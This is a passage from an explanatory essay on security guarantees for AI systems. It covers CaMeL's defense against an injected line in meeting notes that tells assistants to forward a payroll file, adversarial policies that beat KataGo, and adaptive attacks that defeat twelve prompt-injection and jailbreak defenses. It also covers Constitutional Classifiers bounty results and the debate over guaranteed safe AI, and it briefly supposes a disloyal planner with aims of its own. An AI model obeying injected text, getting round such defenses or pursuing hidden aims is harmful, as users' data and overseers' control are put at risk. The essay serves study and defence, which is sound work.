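send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these lines in order. When it reaches `ask_reader`, it gives the notes to the second model, the reader, which can fill in the blank but can't send email or use any other tool.

Suppose a dishonest colleague has added a line to the notes that tells AI assistants to forward the payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary assistant might do so. In CaMeL, the line can't add a step, because the planner finished the program without seeing it. But the line can still cause the reader to return the outside address as Bob's and the payroll file as the document. The program would then send the payroll file to the outside address, even though its steps hadn't changed.

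CaMeL therefore tracks where every value came from and who may see it. The address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule, written in ordinary code, that the owner of an untrusted address must already have permission to read the attachment. The owner of this outside address doesn't, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. No wording in the notes can change the rule, because no language model applies it. seL4 protects a drone's flight controls from hostile camera software in much the same way.

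The guarantee has several gaps, most of which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge:

- It covers actions but not the truth of text. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the email can still make the summary misleading.
- The wrong file can go to the right person. If Bob may read two documents, the notes can make the program send the one he didn't ask for.
- Somebody has to write the rules for each tool. If the rules are too strict, the user gets so many requests for approval that clicking "yes" becomes a habit.
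- Information can leak through side channels. If a program loads an outside web page once for each unit of some secret number, the page's owner can count the visits.

Lean's kernel can check a proof from a hostile author, but CaMeL assumes that its planner is honest. The interpreter trusts values that the planner writes into the program because it assumes they came from the user, so a planner with aims of its own could write in the outside address. CaMeL therefore gives much less protection against a disloyal planner than against malicious data.

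There is also less public evidence for CaMeL than for the older systems. It comes mainly from an analysis of the design and tests by its developers, and no outside red team has published tests of it comparable to DARPA's attacks on the drones.

### What the narrow boundary costs

Mathematicians give up very little by using Lean, since they wanted a proof anyway. Until recently, though, formal proofs took a lot of labor. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The remaining limitation is that the question must be stated exactly, which rules out most of what people ask AI models to do. Software is in between, because some parts of a program have exact requirements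 and others depend on what users want.

ACAS Xu also loses little by having to pass a checker, but only because its job was already narrow. It has five inputs and five possible outputs, and a lookup table previously did the same job.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel accounts. The same kind of agent without CaMeL's guarantees completed 84 percent. CaMeL also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

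CaMeL loses seven points on average, but there is one kind of task it can't do by design. If the user says, "Do whatever is on the to-do list David emailed me," the planner has to write the program without seeing the list. An assistant that can follow David's instructions can also follow an attacker's, unless another mechanism distinguishes them. FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft researchers, is more flexible. Its planner can react to what it finds, while the system tracks whether untrusted data has influenced the planner and blocks risky actions if so.

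The loss of performance is much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last one. In January 2026 Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner has to write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a login window appears. Their agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected models on a standard test. An attacker still couldn't add a new step, but could alter what was on the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of its plan.

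## Chatbots and agents that take open-ended input

Lean and CaMeL rely on a small program to decide what a model's output may do. Most AI models work without one. A chatbot's answer goes straight to a person, and a typical agent reads a web page or an email and then chooses its own next step. The table assesses general-purpose models of this kind on the seven properties used to compare older systems.

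| Property | General chatbots and agents | Could developers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | no, they accept any text and often images | for an agent's actions, but not for what it reads |
| Precise goal | no, people disagree about which answers are harmful | for a few well-defined harms |
| Covers every attacker in the bound | no | so far only for tiny changes to an input |
| Small and fixed | no, they have billions of adjustable numbers and developers often replace them | not for the model, but for a checker around it |
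| Open | partly, since anyone can query them and some are free to download | yes |
| Margin | nobody can count one in spare rounds, as with AES | partly, by adding layers of defense |
| Assumptions kept | often not, because users and web pages can do anything | in closed settings such as a power grid |

The best-developed attempt to cover every attacker comes from research on image classifiers.

### A guarantee about pixels

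Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a defense with a proof. The defense adds random noise to each of many copies of the picture, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and chooses the most common label.

An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change. The proof covers any shift smaller than

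R = (σ/2) × (z(p) − z(q)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p and q are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5, 99 percent of the copies come back as "cat" and the other 1 percent as "dog". Then z(p) is 2.33, z(q) is −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

This is a true capability bound, because it holds however the attacker found the change, but it covers only tiny changes. To measure a change, you square the difference in every color value (on a scale from 0 to 1), add up the squares and take the square root. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, so an attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly can alter each value by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about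 1.73, too large for the guarantee to cover.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly. According to *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), the program estimates them from a sample, so there is a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong. More noise generally allows a larger R but makes the pictures harder to recognize, as *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers work on guarantees for other kinds of change.

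The method can still certify a wrong label. If the model labels 99 percent of the noisy copies of a cat picture "dog", the method certifies "dog". It is also hard to see what would replace pixel distance for a chatbot. Adding "not" to a request barely changes the text but should change the answer, and a chatbot should still refuse a forbidden request that has been completely reworded.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

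The board game Go avoids most of these difficulties. A player has at most 362 legal moves per turn, counting a pass, and the rules settle who has won. Go programs also play far better than any human. A neural network should therefore be more likely to resist skilled attackers in Go than in other settings.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Although the program doesn't play Go well, it wins by luring KataGo into surrounding a group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's stones. KataGo keeps predicting that it will win until long after it has lost. The strategy also works on other superhuman programs, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, an amateur can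 learn to use it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on examples of the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one of their own, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each case the defended program learned to beat the original attacker, so the researchers trained new attackers.

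| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap | 92% with a variant of the trap | 8% |
| Training on examples of the trap | 91% with an unrelated trick | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 90% with a variant of the trap | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% with another variant | 5% |

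For the third defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer, and trained it to professional level. The trap worked on it too. They now suspect the weakness comes from programs learning by playing against themselves.

The defenses helped. KataGo makes fewer mistakes when it examines more positions before each move, and it is superhuman when it examines about 64 or more. At 65,536 positions, the best new attackers won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo and 42 percent against the program with nine rounds of training. A superhuman player still shouldn't lose this often to a trap that amateurs can see. The paper by Tseng and colleagues, last updated in January 2025, reports these results.

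KataGo has a narrow interface, a precise goal, open code and a fully specified environment. But it lacks a security claim that covers every attacker, and its network is too complicated for anyone to derive one by analysis. Its defenders were training it against a list of attacks. The project's website reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Antivirus software can also defend against fixed attacks quickly and easily.

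### Twelve defenses, tested again

Chatbots and agents face two main kinds of attack. One is prompt injection, as in the doctored meeting notes that CaMeL guards against. The other is the jailbreak, in which the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. Many researchers have proposed defenses and reported that almost no attacks got through, but they usually tested the defenses on a fixed set of old attacks.

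In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve of these defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tailored each attack to the defense, used automated methods that learn from failed attempts, and allowed themselves plenty of computing power.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of new automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | emphasizes the user's request | over 95% |
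| RPO | adds protective wording to the prompt | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on known attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filters suspicious text | over 90% |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | runs a hidden test on the text | every case tested |
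| MELON | repeats the task with a hidden prompt | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Old attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 percent of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent of the time. Kerckhoffs's principle matters here as well, because MELON's two figures show that part of its protection depended on attackers not knowing how it worked.

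The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who beat every defense they faced. In a subset of cases used to compare the two approaches, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the humans 100 percent. The 100 percent figure counts a case as a success if any participant managed it, so it doesn't mean that every attempt by a skilled person works.

Most of the defenses were research prototypes, and the attackers had more feedback than real attackers might get. For example, the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should withstand an attacker with that much access. They accept that some defenses can rely on the amount of computation an attack requires, but they distinguish the astronomical amount needed to break a good cipher from a day on a cluster of graphics processors. They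 still think filters are useful against casual attackers. None of the twelve defenses restricts actions according to who supplied the data, as CaMeL does, so the results aren't evidence against that approach.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that monitor a chatbot's conversation and stop it if the chatbot is about to give out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules in plain English for what is allowed and what isn't, has an AI model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

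In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than block every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The researchers reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers, so a trick that works once or twice is much less useful. Testers can measure whether a defense meets this goal, but the goal doesn't cover an attacker who needs only one answer.

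| System tested | Attackers' effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 hours | nobody got answers to all ten questions |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | over 300,000 chats | four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| First-generation design, tested again | 695,000 queries | 13 serious vulnerabilities, four of them universal |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 queries | two serious vulnerabilities, one of them universal |
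| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | five serious vulnerabilities, none universal |
| Version published in January 2026 | over 1,700 hours | no universal jailbreak |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, reports 183 active participants. None got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, which makes a system easier to defend. A later version, practical enough to deploy, refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests than the unguarded model and needed 23.7 percent more computing.

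Anthropic put a demonstration online from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that the four successful teams shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate methods. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, so the threat model failed within a week. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that the company ran another bounty in May, by invitation only, and moved it to its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May.

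*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the later tests. It calls a vulnerability "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found one such vulnerability per 53,000 queries against the first-generation design and one per 113,000 against the classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This is only weak evidence that the second design is stronger, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The evidence is clearer that the final version, which adds a check on the chatbot's internal activity, is more practical to run. It refuses only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needs about a fortieth of the computing of the paper's first improved design.

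The 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are encouraging, but they don't prove that none exists. Nobody in the bounty found one for the two-stage version, yet experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Universal jailbreaks for the first-generation design took an average of 27 hours to find. Nobody knows how long it would take to find one for the final version, or how much time better AI tools would save. The results also come from Anthropic, which designed and tested the system.

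The Xbox One is a closer comparison than AES. Like Anthropic, Microsoft used layers of obstacles, and it hoped to make an attack cost more than it was worth. Anthropic can retrain a classifier after an attack, while Microsoft couldn't change the console's boot ROM. But people can copy a jailbreak for free, without the soldering that the Xbox attack requires.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

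Security engineers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a name field straight into a command in SQL, a database language, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as an instruction.

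*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models lack the same remedy. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

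David C instead treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", like Norm Hardy's compiler, which a user caused to overwrite the billing records. Engineers can make that compiler safe by giving it only the user's permissions. A language model will stay confusable, so David C recommends limiting what it can do with ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. One simple rule is to cut the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

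This is sound advice. Developers can't narrow what an agent reads without making it useless for reading email, but they can narrow what it does. The rule about permissions does make an agent less convenient. An assistant that may not touch the calendar while reading a stranger's email can't accept the stranger's invitation without asking the user. A chatbot has no actions to restrict, since its only output is text that a person reads.

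### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend fixed rules with proofs until they cover even very powerful AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't do what is provably impossible. They proposed computer chips that would refuse to run an AI program without a proof of its safety, and DNA synthesis machines that would refuse to operate without one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, sets out a general design with three parts:

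- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

Suppose an AI controls the heater on a chemical tank that must stay below 50 degrees. The world model only needs to put bounds on the temperature, for example by predicting that each minute of heating adds between half a degree and two degrees. If the tank is at 40, the verifier can approve four minutes of heating, because the temperature will be at most 48. It has to reject six minutes, which could bring the tank to 52, even though the true figure might be 43. The proof no longer guarantees safety if somebody insulates the tank and the temperature starts rising by three degrees a minute.

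Andrew Dickson, a prominent critic, thinks the plan fails at the world model. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the computer's digital design was free of certain errors, not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Self-driving cars also lack a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

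Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the worst dangers. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting conditions, but it took Google years to map one-millionth of a human brain. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, nobody knows which people to model, because its answers could reach anyone. Finally, a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in use matches the one the proof describes.

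### Replies and rejoinders

Defenders of the approach reply that Dickson is asking for more than they need. Martinez Suñe points out that they promise only a calculable risk, not a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the model has to be accurate but not exact, as with the tank. A monitor can watch for readings that the model rules out and, if one appears, hand control to a simpler backup system. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, rather than that the AI's plan is safe for years ahead.

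Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a DNA machine to make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board, not to work out for itself what is harmful. Ranum recommended the same approach for computer programs in 2005, and it is far more practical than simulating a human body. But the proof would then show only that the machine follows the list, and the board would still have to judge what is safe without a proof.

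Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, but rejects its main claims. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that language models, with their billions of parameters, are far too large for verification tools to handle, and that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that it matches the world. In a later exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

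The last objection goes too far. Shannon's theorem about one-time pads was a real guarantee, and a check for duplicate pages would still have protected the KGB's telegrams. The objection about the size of AI models doesn't apply to the main proposal, in which the verifier checks the AI's output and not its internal workings, much as Lean does. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the hard part is making the model of the world match the real one. The most important question for chatbots came from a commenter in the same exchange, who asked how anyone would write a reliable upper limit on what words can do to a human mind.

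Ammann doesn't claim to have an answer. The same essay says the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. So the two sides largely agree about general chatbots, and they disagree mainly about how much of the physical world anyone can model. The approach's defenders hope that many narrow applications will together provide broad protection.

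### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Omohundro predicted in the same exchange that AI would soon make theorem proving powerful and widely available. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the verified xv6 kernel have since confirmed this. That is great progress on the verifier, but Dickson objected mainly to the other two parts, which have progressed much less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but notes that sound models of the physical world are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience in a form that a verifier can check. It cites earlier work that measured how far a learned model departs from its environment, but it is a research plan and not yet a working system.

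The largest test of the idea, Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI program, has changed direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, backed it with £59 million. The original thesis, from early 2024, was that demonstrations in industry would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025 ARIA canceled plans for a team to train specialized AI for the purpose, because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple choosing a new first demonstration, a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

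ARIA also dropped the next phase of its work on physical applications. *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, says that events have disproved its assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can download and run without it. Ammann now directs the program, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann also moved £18 million from training AI to building verification tools.

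Dickson had predicted that formal verification would continue to produce mainly better software, as it does today, and the program has moved in that direction. But ARIA didn't say that modeling the world had proved too hard, and it still plans to extend its tools to physical systems. For now it is concentrating on cybersecurity, where verified software on the HACMS drones had already resisted skilled attackers. Its 2026 funding call had one track for teams that build verified components and another for teams that try to break them.
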